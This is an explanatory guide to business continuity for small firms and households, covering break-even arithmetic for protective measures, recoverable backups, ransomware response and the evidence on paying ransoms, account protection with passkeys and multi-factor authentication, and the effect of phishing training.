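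The expected yearly loss from a failure is the chance that it happens in a year multiplied by the loss if it does. A protective measure saves some share of that loss, so it pays when

chance × loss × share of loss avoided > yearly cost.

Suppose the café's owner guesses that the till software has a 10% chance each year of failing for a full day, which would close the café and lose it 1,200. The expected loss is 120 a year. Order pads and a printed price list would save half of the day's trade, cutting the expected loss by 60 a year. They cost 30 a year, including the time to keep them current, so they are worth buying.

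The 10% is only a guess, so the owner can instead work out the chance at which a measure breaks even, which is its yearly cost divided by the loss it avoids, and judge whether the real chance is higher or lower. The order pads break even at 30 ÷ 600, or 5%, so they are worth buying if such a day comes more often than once in twenty years. A mobile data connection that takes over when the broadband fails might cost 120 a year. If half of the till's failures come from the broadband, the connection breaks even at 120 ÷ 600, or 20%.

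You can't simply add the savings from two measures together. Once the order pads have halved the loss to 600, the mobile connection can save only half of what remains, or 300, and its break-even chance rises to 40%. It's usually best to start with the cheapest measure and then recalculate. The estimated share of loss avoided may also be too high. For example, a contract that promises an engineer within two hours avoids almost nothing if the fault is in the vendor's own data centre.

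Owners may also overestimate what preparation costs. According to Sondberg, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation, small-business leaders in America guess that preparing for disasters would take about 30% of yearly revenue, while the real figure is nearer 5%. That figure covers disasters of all kinds, including floods and storms, and the measures here cost far less. If the café opens 300 days a year, 5% of its revenue is 30,000, as much as it would lose by closing for 25 days. Filling most of the gaps in the café's table would cost a few hundred at most.

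The rule works badly for losses that a firm could not survive. An expected yearly loss of 500 might mean losing 500 every year or a 1% chance each year of losing 50,000, and only the second could close the café. In a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026), about a third of small-business leaders said they could keep paying staff for only weeks during a temporary closure. Yet of those whose firms had suffered a disaster or major disruption, 53% had needed more than three months to resume normal operations.

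It's better for the family to set a fixed minimum for medication, such as always keeping at least a week's tablets in the house where the prescription allows it, than to put a price on missed doses. They can use the rule for everything else.

### Where the chances come from

A firm's own history is a weak guide to how often its systems will fail. If a till has gone three years without a day-long failure, the true rate could still be as high as about one a year. By a standard rule of thumb, after n years without an event, the upper limit on its yearly rate at 95% confidence is about 3 ÷ n. Even ten years without a failure are consistent with a rate of 30% a year. The owner therefore can't tell from experience whether the yearly chance is 5% or 20%, and the choice between the order pads and the mobile connection depends on that difference.

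Published figures help with some risks. According to DSIT, ransomware attacks affected 1% of British businesses in the latest official survey, down from 3% in each of the two previous ones. The share affected by attacks that meet the legal definition of a computer crime was lower, at about 1% in the previous survey and under 0.5% in the one before. An owner could therefore reasonably use anything from 0.5% to 3%, though the café may not resemble the average business.

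The rule needs the average cost of a failure, but typical costs are easier to find. The median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0, while one in twenty micro and small businesses put it at £4,000 or more. DSIT warns that very expensive incidents are rare and difficult to measure in a survey of this size. If 99 breaches cost nothing and the hundredth costs £50,000, the median is £0 but the average is £500. A survey that missed the hundredth breach would also give an average of £0.

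Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs*, examined 281 security weaknesses that a free university clinic found in 22 small American firms. They linked each weakness to the kind of attack it would allow and the likely result. In seven of the eight areas of security they identified, the most common path began with an exposed device or account and led through a stolen password to a break-in. They also found that assessors could drop enough topics to cut the number of questions by 24% and still catch 97% of the critical weaknesses.

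These findings are useful for deciding what to check first, but they don't include a yearly chance of attack. The researchers say the model shows associations within their sample and does not predict what will happen to other firms. The sample covers only firms that sought or accepted help.

Abdelmagid, Ezell and McShane (2026), in *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification*, go further and estimate how much a firm's risk would fall under "zero trust", which means checking every request for access instead of trusting anyone already inside the network. Their model, a network of linked probabilities, runs simulations based on records of real attacks. These records leave out firms that nobody attacked, so they are better for comparing kinds of attack than for estimating how often one will hit a given café. The model also counts companies with up to 1,500 employees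 as small or medium-sized.

None of these sources estimates the chance that a till vendor, a pharmacy's system or a broadband line will fail for a day. The vendor's incident history is probably the best place to start, though it is only the vendor's account. It makes sense to try a low and a high estimate of the chance and see whether the decision changes. If the expected savings exceed the price at both, the measure is worth buying.

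### How many organisations have a plan

A continuity plan is this list in writing, with instructions for keeping each task going. In DSIT's survey, 33% of businesses and 20% of charities had one that covered cyber security. The share was 29% among micro businesses, 44% among small ones (down from 53% a year earlier) and 85% among large ones.

The American figures are similar. In the foundation's survey, 31% of small firms had a disaster plan and 20% had set aside money for one, although 94% were confident they would recover completely. Glenn (2024) reported that 26% had a plan, with the same level of confidence, so planning has risen slightly.

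One British survey found far more preparation. SME Today reports that 85% of organisations had a continuity plan in 2025 and that nine in ten had tested parts of their recovery in the past year. Databarracks, the company behind the survey, sells recovery services, and its respondents are probably larger organisations with their own IT staff. DSIT also counts only plans that cover cyber security, which explains some of the difference. The official figure is the better guide for a café or a small charity.

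There is less evidence on whether businesses test their plans. A survey about supply disruption, reported by the Globe Gazette, found that 51% of businesses with a plan for disruptions had never tested it. Together with the British and American figures, this suggests that about one small business in six has a tested plan. This is a rough guess, because the surveys come from two countries and asked about different kinds of plan.

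A test can be simple. On a quiet afternoon, the café's owner can unplug the broadband router and try to serve the next ten customers. The family can put the main phone in a drawer for a day and try to reorder the medication without it. They may find that the pharmacy's number is stored only on that phone.

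## Keeping data recoverable, and recovering from ransomware

A shop can use another card reader while one is broken, but the only protection against losing customer records or family photos is a copy made beforehand. A recoverable backup is a copy that the failure or attacker cannot reach and that someone has successfully restored in a test.

Many organisations with backups still fail to recover all their data after a ransomware attack. *Ransomware Economics*, the Dutch study by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues of 481 attacks, found that 287 organisations had some kind of backup when criminals encrypted their files. Of these, 122 recovered everything from it, 87 recovered part and 78 recovered nothing.

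### What makes a backup recoverable

1. Make at least two copies of anything you could not replace, on different equipment.
2. Keep one copy where neither your main password nor your network can reach it.
3. Keep older versions, so that a new copy does not overwrite the last good one.
4. Restore the data to a different computer, and time it.

The second step matters most against ransomware, because attackers look for backups and delete them. *Ransomware*, by Meurs, Junger and colleagues, describes how attackers usually get into one computer, move on to others until they control the network, sometimes copy the data, and encrypt the files near the end. By the time a ransom note appears, they may have had days or weeks to find every copy reachable from the network.

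The cheapest copy that attackers can't reach is an external drive that you unplug after each backup. An online backup service can also work if its account has its own password and you don't save that password on any of the computers it protects. Some services also let you lock copies so that nobody, including you, can delete them for a set period.

Some people rely on a storage box, a small networked device with several disks that lets its owner open files from anywhere over the internet. *NAS-ransomware* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2022) examined 78 attacks on these boxes that victims reported to the Dutch police between January 2019 and July 2022. Private individuals made up 63% of the victims. The average demand was €1,654, low for ransomware, but 69% of the victims had no backup of the files and only 11% recovered everything. Many lost photos and videos they couldn't put a price on.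 A storage box is a reasonable place for a first copy, but the owner also needs a second copy that isn't permanently online.

File syncing is not a backup either, because services such as Dropbox, OneDrive and iCloud copy every change on one device to the others. If ransomware scrambles a photo on the family laptop, the syncing program uploads the scrambled file as a new version, and a second laptop downloads it a few minutes later. Deletions spread in the same way. Syncing does help if someone loses a laptop, and most services keep deleted files and old versions for a limited time, often 30 days. But the damage may go unnoticed for longer than that, and an intruder who has the account password can often empty the bin.

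Older versions matter because people can be slow to notice a damaged file. Suppose a backup program runs every night and keeps the last seven copies. If a file goes bad on 1 March and its owner notices on 12 March, all seven copies contain the bad file. Keeping seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies would let the owner go back a year. This takes less space than 23 full copies because most programs store only what has changed.

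KVK's *Slachtoffer van ransomware*, a story from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce that may be illustrative, gives another reason to keep older backups. An employee at a video-editing firm opened a fake invoice, but the screens went black only some weeks later. The firm restored its files from the previous month's backup, because a copy from the night before might have contained the ransomware too. But the firm could have lost up to a month's work, since anything newer than the backup couldn't be restored from it.

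The last step, the test, should cover how long a restore takes as well as whether it works. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so downloading it over a 100-megabit connection takes at least 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours. Reading it from a drive at 100 megabytes a second takes less than three hours. A clinic that can manage for only one day without its records can't rely on the download alone.

A test of restoring from backup should use a computer that has never held the data, and only the passwords you would still have after an attack. It should include opening the accounts or bookings in the program that uses them, because a folder can look complete while the database inside it is damaged.

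### When the supplier loses the data

An attack on an online service can also reach the vendor's backups, which customers tend to assume are good. On 18 August 2023, attackers got into CloudNordic, a Danish company that hosted websites and files for other firms, and encrypted its servers and both its main and reserve backups. CloudNordic believed that some servers were already infected when it moved them to a new data centre, where staff connected them to the network used to manage everything else. The company refused to pay the ransom, and most of its customers lost everything they had stored there.

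Fire can also destroy data. On 10 March 2021 a fire destroyed one of the French company OVH's data centres in Strasbourg and damaged another. Facepunch, which makes the online game Rust, permanently lost the data on its European servers. Some customers who had paid OVH for backups learned afterwards that it had kept them in the same building as the originals.

On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, took hundreds of public services offline. It also destroyed G-Drive, where civil servants stored about 858 terabytes of working files. Officials had kept no other copy because they considered the system too large to back up. The Ministry of Personnel Management suffered most because it had told its staff to keep all their work there.

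UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members, came close to a similar loss in May 2024, when Google Cloud deleted its private cloud. A Google employee had left one setting blank when creating the private cloud, so the system gave it a one-year term and deleted it when the year ended. UniSuper kept a duplicate in a second location, but the deletion removed that too, according to the two companies' joint statement. Other backups survived, including some with a different provider, and members could log in again after about a week. A live duplicate protects against a broken machine, but like a synced folder, it can copy a mistaken deletion.

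A small firm can keep its own copy of the data its vendor holds, since it can't inspect the vendor's backups. Most booking, accounting and email services can export their data as spreadsheets or ordinary files. The four-person clinic could download its patient list, next month's appointments and its unpaid invoices in perhaps 15 minutes a month. The receptionist can work from these files for a few days or load them into another vendor's system, though they don't replace the vendor's program. The clinic should encrypt the drive that holds them, because losing an unencrypted drive of patient records is a data breach.

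### What it costs

These are rough prices in pounds, for a household with half a terabyte of files and a clinic with one terabyte.

| Part | Household, per year | Clinic, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplugged drives | One £70 drive every five years, updated monthly: £14 | Two £80 drives every four years, swapped weekly, one always off the premises: £40 |
| Online backup with older versions | £80 | £400 |
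| Copy of what vendors hold | Occasional export by hand: free | Separate backup of email and shared documents: £150 |
| Paid time | None | 12 hours at £25, including two test restores: £300 |
| Total | £94 | £890 |

Suppose losing its records would cost the clinic £30,000. If the full set of backups costs £890 a year and would prevent the whole loss, it breaks even when the chance of losing the records is about 3% a year (890 ÷ 30,000). Ransomware alone might not justify that cost, since the share of businesses affected each year has ranged from under 0.5% to 3% in the official British surveys. But the backups also help if a disk fails, someone deletes the wrong folder or a vendor loses the data.

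Buying the drives first makes sense. With about four hours a year to swap them, they cost the clinic £140 and break even at roughly 0.5%. A household that wants to spend as little as possible can also buy a drive and keep it at a relative's home between backups.

### Whether backups keep victims from paying

The finding that recoverable backups make victims 27 times less likely to pay comes from *Ransomware Economics*. Meurs and colleagues began with 525 attacks reported to the Dutch police from 2019 to 2022, and 116 cases from a firm that helps victims recover. Removing failed attacks, attacks on individuals and duplicates left 481 organisations. Of the 430 with payment data, 121 (28%) had paid. The median payment was €35,000, but a few very large payments raised the average to €431,002.

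| Backup at the time of the attack | Victims | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 104 | 27% |
| Yes, but recovered nothing | 78 | 58% |
| Yes, recovered part | 87 | 28% |
| Yes, recovered everything | 122 | 11% |

Victims whose backups failed paid the ransom about twice as often as those who had never had backups. The researchers suggest that firms with valuable data are more likely to keep backups and have more reason to pay if those backups fail.

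To separate such influences, the study uses a hurdle model. Its first part estimates the chance that a victim pays at all. The second looks only at victims who paid and estimates how much. The expected payment is then

chance of paying × expected amount if the victim pays.

Both parts of the model take account of the year, the victim's revenue, its insurance and backups, whether the attackers stole data, and whether the victim hired the recovery firm, went to the police or did both. The model covers the 382 victims with complete records.

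The figure of 27 compares the odds of paying for victims who recovered everything with the odds for victims who had no backup. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If a victim with no backup has a 50% chance of paying, their odds are 1. Dividing by 27.4 gives odds of 0.036 for a victim who recovered everything, which is a chance of about 3.5%. The second victim is about 14 times less likely to pay, not 27. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% margin of error from roughly 8 to 90.

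The odds differ about threefold in the raw figures, so most of the 27-fold difference comes from the model's adjustments and from leaving out victims with incomplete records. The paper doesn't separate these effects, but the most likely reason for the increase is the recovery firm's clients, 52% of whom paid, compared with 21% of victims who went only to the police. An estimate that changes this much with adjustment is a poor basis for planning. The raw shares are easier to defend, with 11% of victims who could restore everything paying, compared with 27% of those with no backup.

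Uneven reporting to the police distorts these shares, but it leaves the ratio between the odds unchanged as long as it affects victims with and without backups equally. If firms that restored their files told nobody about the attack, the study would understate how much backups help.

Other weaknesses are harder to correct. One person classified every case, because the police files were confidential. Most victims were also bigger than a café. In trade, the largest sector in the data, the median victim had annual revenue of about €4 million.

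### Stolen data and insurance

Attackers had certainly stolen data from 88 of the victims, and 40% of these paid, compared with 25% of the rest. But in the model, theft has no clear effect on whether a victim pays. The way the researchers identified theft may hide an effect. They counted it when network records showed large uploads or when the data appeared on a gang's website. Gangs mostly publish the data of victims who refuse to pay, so counting published data adds more of these victims to the theft group.

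Theft does raise the amount. The paper's summary gives a factor of 5.5, which the university and the press have repeated, but the coefficient in its results table works out at 4.4.

Thirteen victims restored everything and paid anyway, an average of about €1.5 million each. Some presumably wanted to stop the criminals publishing stolen files, which backups can't do. Payment can't guarantee it either, because victims can't check that the criminals have deleted their copy. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), from a company that handles extortion cases, reports that only 15% of clients whose data was stolen but not encrypted paid in the second quarter of 2026, a historic low. Coveware attributes the general fall in payments to victims' growing awareness that paying can turn out badly. According to SecurityWeek, Coveware expects gangs to go back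 to encrypting files, which would make backups more valuable.

A small organisation can reduce the harm from data theft by holding less data. For example, a thief can't publish former patients' records if the clinic deleted them when its legal duty to keep them ended.

Press accounts differ on how insurance affects ransoms. TechRadar's *Ransomware operators are demanding more if they detect cyber-insurance* reports that gangs generally ask for 2.8 times as much when they find a policy. The University of Twente reports that insured victims paid up to 2.8 times as much but were no more likely to pay. The paper supports the university's version, because it measures what victims paid and doesn't test how attackers respond to finding a policy.

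In the raw figures, 44% of insured victims paid the ransom, compared with 24% of uninsured victims, which may be why people think insurance makes paying more likely. The difference disappears in the model, although the margin of error is wide enough to include a near doubling of the odds. The researchers suggest that insured victims may pay more because someone else is paying.

### What owners expect to do

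Police files can't show that backups themselves change the decision to pay, because better-run firms may both keep backups and cope better without their data. A vignette experiment avoids this problem by randomly varying the details of an imagined situation, so well-run firms are as likely as others to get any given version. Matthijsse, Moneva and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Examining ransomware payment decision-making among small- and medium-sized enterprises*, asking 445 owners and managers of small and medium-sized firms in the Netherlands to imagine a ransomware attack.

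The owners generally thought they were unlikely to pay. They thought it more likely when the story gave them no backup, and when a cybersecurity company advised it. Whether they could afford the ransom seemed to make no difference. Advice to pay may partly explain why the recovery firm's clients paid so often in the police study, though firms in worse trouble are also more likely to call for help. An owner advised to pay should ask which other options the adviser has ruled out, and why.

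People are more likely to say they would pay a ransom than to pay one when attacked. Gassmann, Gourmelon and Benenson (2024) asked more than 800 Germans to imagine an attack on a private computer. About 44% said they would pay to get their data back and 39% to keep it secret, a difference that could be due to chance. Voce and Morgan (2026) interviewed 33 Australian victims for *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*. Most had been attacked outside work, and only one had paid. The Hague University of Applied Sciences' *Negotiating, Paying, and Reporting After Ransomware Victimisation* covers 856 Dutch citizens and 188 business owners who had been victims at some point. Most had not paid, and none of the citizens or freelancers had negotiated.

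The experiment is therefore better evidence of what makes people more likely to pay than of how many will pay. Its result on backups agrees with the police files, which have different weaknesses.

### How many victims can restore, and how fast

In 2023, 58% of Dutch ransomware victims had no backup, according to Digital Government's *Most Ransomware Victims Had No Backup in Place* (2024), which summarises a yearly report on organisations with more than 100 staff. By 2025, 72% of victims had a usable backup, according to the latest of these reports, the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2025*.

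These shares are based on few cases. The 2025 report counts about 92 attacks, but its percentages appear to cover only the 40 that recovery firms handled. For example, it gives the share of victims who reported to the police as 33%, which matches the 13 of those 40 cases that also appear in police records, not the 65 police reports among all 92 attacks. Part of the improvement may still be real. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a security company's survey of organisations with 100 to 5,000 staff, found that the share using backups to recover encrypted data rose from 54% to 66% in a year.

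Smaller firms are less prepared. Security Management's *Meerderheid ransomware-slachtoffers in 2023 geen back-up* (2024) cites a Dutch government survey in which 32% of the self-employed and 23% of firms with up to 25 staff either did not back up their main data at least weekly or didn't know whether anyone did.

Even with a backup, recovering from ransomware can take days or weeks. In the Dutch figures for 2025, 43% of victims took more than three days to recover and 15% took a week or more. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) reports slower recovery, with 55% of organisations recovered within a week and 16% needing between one and six months. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the U.S. 2026* (2026) puts the American share recovered within a week at 53%. The Sophos surveys may define recovery more strictly, and their respondents probably have more systems to rebuild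 than a clinic does. Even so, a small office should plan to work on paper for at least a week after a ransomware attack.

Estimates of how many victims pay vary just as much. NCSC's *Jaarbeeld Ransomware 2024* (2025) shows a rise from 18% to 29% in a year, but the number who paid rose only from 10 to 13, which could easily be chance. In the Sophos survey, 48% of organisations with encrypted data paid. The shares that paid and that used backups add up to 114%, and 2% recovered nothing, so at least 16% must have done both. Some of those who did both probably had backups that were incomplete or too slow to restore.

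### The first days of an attack

Aim to finish the first four steps within hours and the next two within a day. The rest can take a week or more.

1. Disconnect every affected computer from the network, and unplug any backup drive. Leave the computers switched on if you can, because their memory may hold evidence or even the key.
2. Check that the attack is real by trying to open your files.
3. Photograph the ransom note and write down what happened and when.
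4. Call for help on a phone, since the attackers may be reading your email. Call whoever runs your computers, then your insurer if you have one, then the police.
5. Find out whether you must report a data breach. In the European Union and Britain, organisations generally have 72 hours from learning of a breach to tell the data protection regulator, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Losing access to personal records can count as a breach even if nobody stole them.
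6. Look for a free key on No More Ransom, a website that Europol and the Dutch police help to run.
7. Change your passwords from a clean device, starting with email.
8. Wipe the affected computers, reinstall their software with the latest updates and close the route the attackers used.
9. Restore the data from a copy that is older than the break-in, starting with the tasks that have the shortest tolerable outage.

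The second step can save a lot of trouble. Some of the Australian victims had received only an email quoting an old password, which criminals had probably taken from another company's data breach. Nothing on their computers had changed. They deleted the message, changed their passwords and ran a virus scan.

Ransom notes often set a deadline and warn the victim not to tell anyone. The Australian victims usually had between 48 hours and seven days, which is enough time to ring someone. Voce and Morgan found that most victims ignored the warning and asked friends, colleagues or relatives who knew about computers for help. One man's two adult sons told him not to reply, reinstalled his computer, changed the router's password and recovered most of his files from a backup. Several others asked nobody, because they blamed themselves or didn't know who could help. It helps to have the name and number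 of someone to call written on paper before an attack.

The Dutch police form for private victims, *Hulpmiddel ransomware particulier* (Politie, 2025), is a useful model for the record in the third step. It covers the name and version of the ransomware, the attackers' payment and email addresses, and whether backups restored all the files. Victims who report an attack occasionally get their files back. After a police operation against Deadbolt, a gang that attacked storage boxes, victims who had already reported their cases could get a free key. Keeping a copy of the encrypted files is also useful, even if nobody can open them now, because a key may become available later.

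Governments generally advise against paying a ransom. The Dutch government explained in a written answer (Tweede Kamer, 2026) that it urges victims not to pay because payments keep the gangs in business, but hasn't made paying illegal because it doesn't want to treat victims as criminals. It also acknowledged that paying can limit a victim's losses in the short term. A firm that has no backup and will close without its data may still decide to pay. It should first ask the attackers to unlock a few files as proof that they can, and ask a lawyer whether sanctions forbid paying that gang.

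### How recovery fails

*Ransomware*, the earlier Dutch paper, repeats a claim that 85% of attempts to restore a backup fail. The later study doesn't support a figure that high. It found that 27% of victims with backups recovered nothing, though 57% recovered only some or none of their data.

Recovery can fail because attackers have deleted the backups, though keeping the backup drive unplugged largely prevents this. It can also fail because of how the victim set up the backups. The backup program may have stopped months earlier without anyone noticing, or may never have covered the files that staff saved on their desktops. The password that unlocks the backup may exist only on the computer that the attackers encrypted. A test restore on a different computer would reveal all three of these problems.

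Some working backups take too long to restore. Many companies don't know how long a full restore takes, as Meurs and colleagues point out, and may consider paying the ransom to get back to work sooner. A firm that has timed a test restore knows whether it can wait that long instead of paying.

Recovery can also fail because people rush it. An owner who plugs the only intact backup drive into an infected computer may lose that copy too, so it's safer to duplicate the drive on a clean computer first. Attackers can encrypt the restored files again if they still have a working password or the flaw they used hasn't been fixed.

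If the attack came through a managed service provider, all of its clients will need help at the same time, and a four-person clinic is unlikely to be helped first. At least one member of staff should therefore know how to open the spare drive on a clean laptop and print the next day's appointments.

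## Protecting accounts and getting back into them

Restored files are of little use if their owner can't sign in to the email, payroll or booking service that uses them. An intruder may get into any account, or the owner may get locked out, and reducing one of these risks often increases the other.

Most accounts have several ways in, such as a password with a code from a phone, or a reset link sent by email. An intruder needs only one of them to work, while the owner is locked out only if all of them fail. As an invented example, suppose that each year you have a 5% chance of losing the phone you sign in with and a 10% chance of mislaying a sheet of printed backup codes. If the two losses are independent, you have a 0.5% chance of losing both. If criminals have a 0.1% chance each year of getting past the phone, allowing password resets by text message might add another 1 percentage point,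 making a break-in eleven times as likely. The best backup methods are therefore those that a stranger on the internet can't use, such as printed codes kept in a drawer.

*Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024) describes the account access graph, a map of which devices, passwords and accounts open which others. Researchers can use it to score an account's security and accessibility separately. Email is usually at the centre of the graph because an emailed reset link is the most common way to recover other accounts, according to research cited in *A Transcontinental Analysis of Account Remediation Protocols of Popular Websites* (2023). It therefore makes sense to protect the main mailbox first.

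### How each method works

A password manager is a program that makes up a long random password for each site and keeps them all in an encrypted file that the user opens with one master password. If criminals steal a password from one site, it won't work on any other. The program also offers to fill in a password only at the site's real address, so if it doesn't offer one on a familiar-looking page, the page may be fake.

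The second proof in multi-factor authentication is usually a code sent by text message, a code from an app, or an approval button in an app. A fake sign-in page can defeat all three, in what security specialists call an adversary-in-the-middle attack. The victim types the password and code into the fake page, and the criminal's computer passes them to the real site within seconds, which lets the criminal in. Computer Weekly notes that text codes are also weak because criminals can persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to their own SIM card. Authsignal, a company that sells sign-in software, describes criminals who keep sending approval requests until a tired user taps yes.

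A passkey replaces the password with a pair of linked digital keys. *Passkeys explained*, by Parkyn, describes how it works. The private key stays on your device or in your password manager, and the website receives only the public one. When you sign in, the site sends your device a request, which you approve with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Your device answers using the private key, and the site checks the answer against the public key. Your browser also gives your device the site's address. A fake site has the wrong address, so your device finds no matching key and sends nothing.

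A hardware key is a small device that plugs into a computer or is tapped against a phone and can hold passkeys that never leave it. Passkeys on phones usually sync between devices through an Apple, Google or password manager account. Syncing makes a lost phone less serious, but *Device-Bound vs. Synced Credentials* (2025) points out that security then depends mainly on the company that does the syncing.

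| Method | Guessed or reused password | Fake page that relays the sign-in | Hijacked phone number | Most likely lockout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password manager alone | Stops it | Gives a warning | No effect | Forgotten master password |
| Text code | Stops it | Fails | Fails | Lost number, no signal |
| Code from an app | Stops it | Fails | Stops it | Lost phone |
| Tap to approve | Stops it, unless the user taps yes | Fails | Stops it | Lost phone |
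| Passkey or hardware key | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Lost key, closed Apple or Google account |

None of these methods protects an account after you have signed in. Websites leave a small file in your browser so that you don't have to sign in again on every page, and malicious software can copy that file so that someone else can use your account from another device. Installing updates promptly makes it harder for such software to get onto your device.

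### How much a second proof helps

The best-known measurement of how well multi-factor authentication works is now several years old. Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied business accounts at Microsoft, their employer, between April and September 2022. Many victims change their password without telling anyone about the break-in, so specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers scaled the results up to all accounts. They estimate that intruders got into about 1% of accounts without multi-factor authentication and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.2%.

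The paper also reports that more than 99.99% of protected accounts stayed safe over five months. About 99% of unprotected accounts also stayed safe in that time, so the comparison between the two groups is more useful than the 99.99% figure alone.

In a second, harder test, the researchers examined 7,861 protected accounts where attackers already had the right password and tried to use it. The second proof kept attackers out of 98.6% of them. Text codes failed in 1.66% of cases and app approvals in 0.97%, so an app is better, but having a second proof matters much more than which kind it is. A 2019 Google study of personal accounts found that extra checks stopped all automated attacks and 96% of mass phishing, but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person.

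The 99% figure probably slightly overstates the benefit of a second proof of identity, because firms that use one may be better run anyway, and because the sample would have missed any intruder who got past it without looking suspicious. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) still says that a second proof can block over 99% of attacks on accounts. But Virtualization Review's *Refining Your Cybersecurity Strategy Based on Data* (2025), drawing on the same Microsoft data, reports that more than 97% of those attacks are just password guessing. A second proof that stopped only guessing would therefore block more than 97% of attacks. Among attackers who get round it, copying a signed-in session with malicious software is ten times as common as using a fake page.

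The rare attacks can be expensive. *Insurers Made MFA Standard. Now They Need To Ask Which Kind* (Hinton, 2026) retells a case from the insurer Travelers. A manufacturer required a second proof of identity on every account but allowed text codes. An attacker relayed the chief financial officer's sign-in, took over the account and sent fraudulent transfers worth £150,000. Travelers also blamed the lack of payment checks outside email. Phoning a number already on file before paying a new bank account costs nothing and would probably have stopped the transfers.

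### Whether individuals should switch to passkeys

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) began recommending passkeys to the public in April 2026. It had held back a year earlier because of practical problems, including the difficulty of moving passkeys between Android and Apple phones. The NCSC concluded that criminals can phish every older kind of second proof, and that passkeys are at least as secure against all the common attacks. It based this on an analysis of how each method works, not on counts of break-ins. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standard, reprinted the assessment as *Passkeys are more secure than traditional ways to log in*. According to Microsoft figures quoted by the NCSC, an average sign-in takes 8 seconds with a passkey and 69 with a password and a second proof.

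In *I don't like passkeys* (2026), Hawksley, a computer science student at the University of Warwick, accepts that passkeys suit companies but argues that individuals are more likely to lose an account through a lost device or an automated ban than through an attacker relaying their sign-in. You can't copy a passkey off a hardware key, so you need two or three keys, each registered on every site. Many keys hold only 25 to 100 accounts. An account is also only as safe as its weakest recovery method, so if a site still allows a reset by text message, an attacker can use that instead. Hawksley recommends a password manager with a separate app for codes, though passkeys are a big improvement for people who reuse passwords.

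Nobody seems to have counted permanent lockouts well enough to settle which risk is larger. The Californian students' failed sign-ins were mostly momentary. Hawksley objects to having passkeys without a safe spare, so the two sides are closer than they look. A reasonable compromise is to use passkeys or hardware keys, with a spare and no text-message reset, on the few accounts that give access to others or move money. A password manager and an app are enough for the rest. In April, the NCSC was not yet recommending passkeys for business applications, according to Computer Weekly.

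### Basic security packages and insurers' data

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organisations for five basic measures: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over who can use which account, and protection against malicious software. In an October 2024 speech, a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim and that this proved the scheme worked.

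The figure is weaker evidence than that because, according to the NCSC, which runs the scheme, it comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. That provider has a commercial interest in the scheme's success, and the government was promoting its own programme. An earlier figure of 80% is somewhat easier to interpret because it compares certified organisations with uncertified ones that held the same policy, according to CyberSmart (2024), which is itself in the certification business.

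The certified firms are also unusual. The Record reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible. A firm that volunteers for a security inspection was probably careful already. The UK government's own evaluation, summarised in *Cyber Essentials scheme*, concludes that the certificate protects organisations of all sizes. It also reports that 82% of certified organisations were confident in the scheme, but that figure measures their opinion of it. The five measures are sensible and probably do reduce risk, but an organisation should not expect a certificate to cut its own risk by 92%.

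Insurers' figures are better evidence of what goes wrong. *Business email compromise dominates SME cyber claims* (Richardson, 2026) reports that most claims from small firms at Emergence, an Australian cyber insurer, involve business email compromise, in which a criminal uses or imitates a mailbox to redirect payments. Insurers see only their own customers' insured losses, so quiet thefts and short outages hardly appear. They also sell more policies when customers feel at risk, but they pay when a protective measure fails, so they have good reason to learn which measures work.

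Insurers' data is now little help in judging multi-factor authentication as such. According to Hinton, between 90% and 100% of organisations applying through the broker Marsh say they have it, so Marsh can no longer use the answer to tell safe customers from risky ones. The firm that lost £150,000 could also have said it had multi-factor authentication.

### Phishing training

Many employers send staff fake phishing messages and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital group, and published the results in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025).

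In the eight-month trial in 2023, the hospital group randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Each employee received one fake message a month from a set of ten, in an order that varied between subgroups. In four groups, employees who clicked on a message saw a lesson, which was either a page to read or an interactive exercise and gave either general advice or advice about that message. In the fifth, they saw only an error page.

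Trained staff clicked on fake messages less often than untrained staff, by 1.7 percentage points. Their odds of clicking were about 9.5% lower (margin of error 5% to 14%), so the effect is real but small. The content of the message mattered far more than the training. A fake request to reset an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while a fake change to the holiday policy fooled 30.8%. By the end of the study, 56% of staff had clicked at least once. How recently staff had taken the compulsory yearly security course made no detectable difference.

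An attacker needs only one person to click. If a message fools 10% of people, the chance that at least one of a café's six staff clicks is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Cutting the click rate by 1.7 percentage points lowers that chance to about 41%.

Training probably did so little because few people took it in. More than half of the lessons ended within ten seconds, and staff finished only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Proofpoint, whose training platform the hospital group used, calls the results predictable and offers advice on doing better. It has a commercial interest in training, but the low completion rates do suggest that better lessons might achieve more.

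Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, found similar problems in records of 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one fake message clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between people, but clicking and then seeing the lesson seems to have raised the chance of clicking on the next message by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that clearly asked staff to report suspicious messages largely removed this effect. The study had no untrained group, so it is better evidence about which lessons to choose than about whether to give any.

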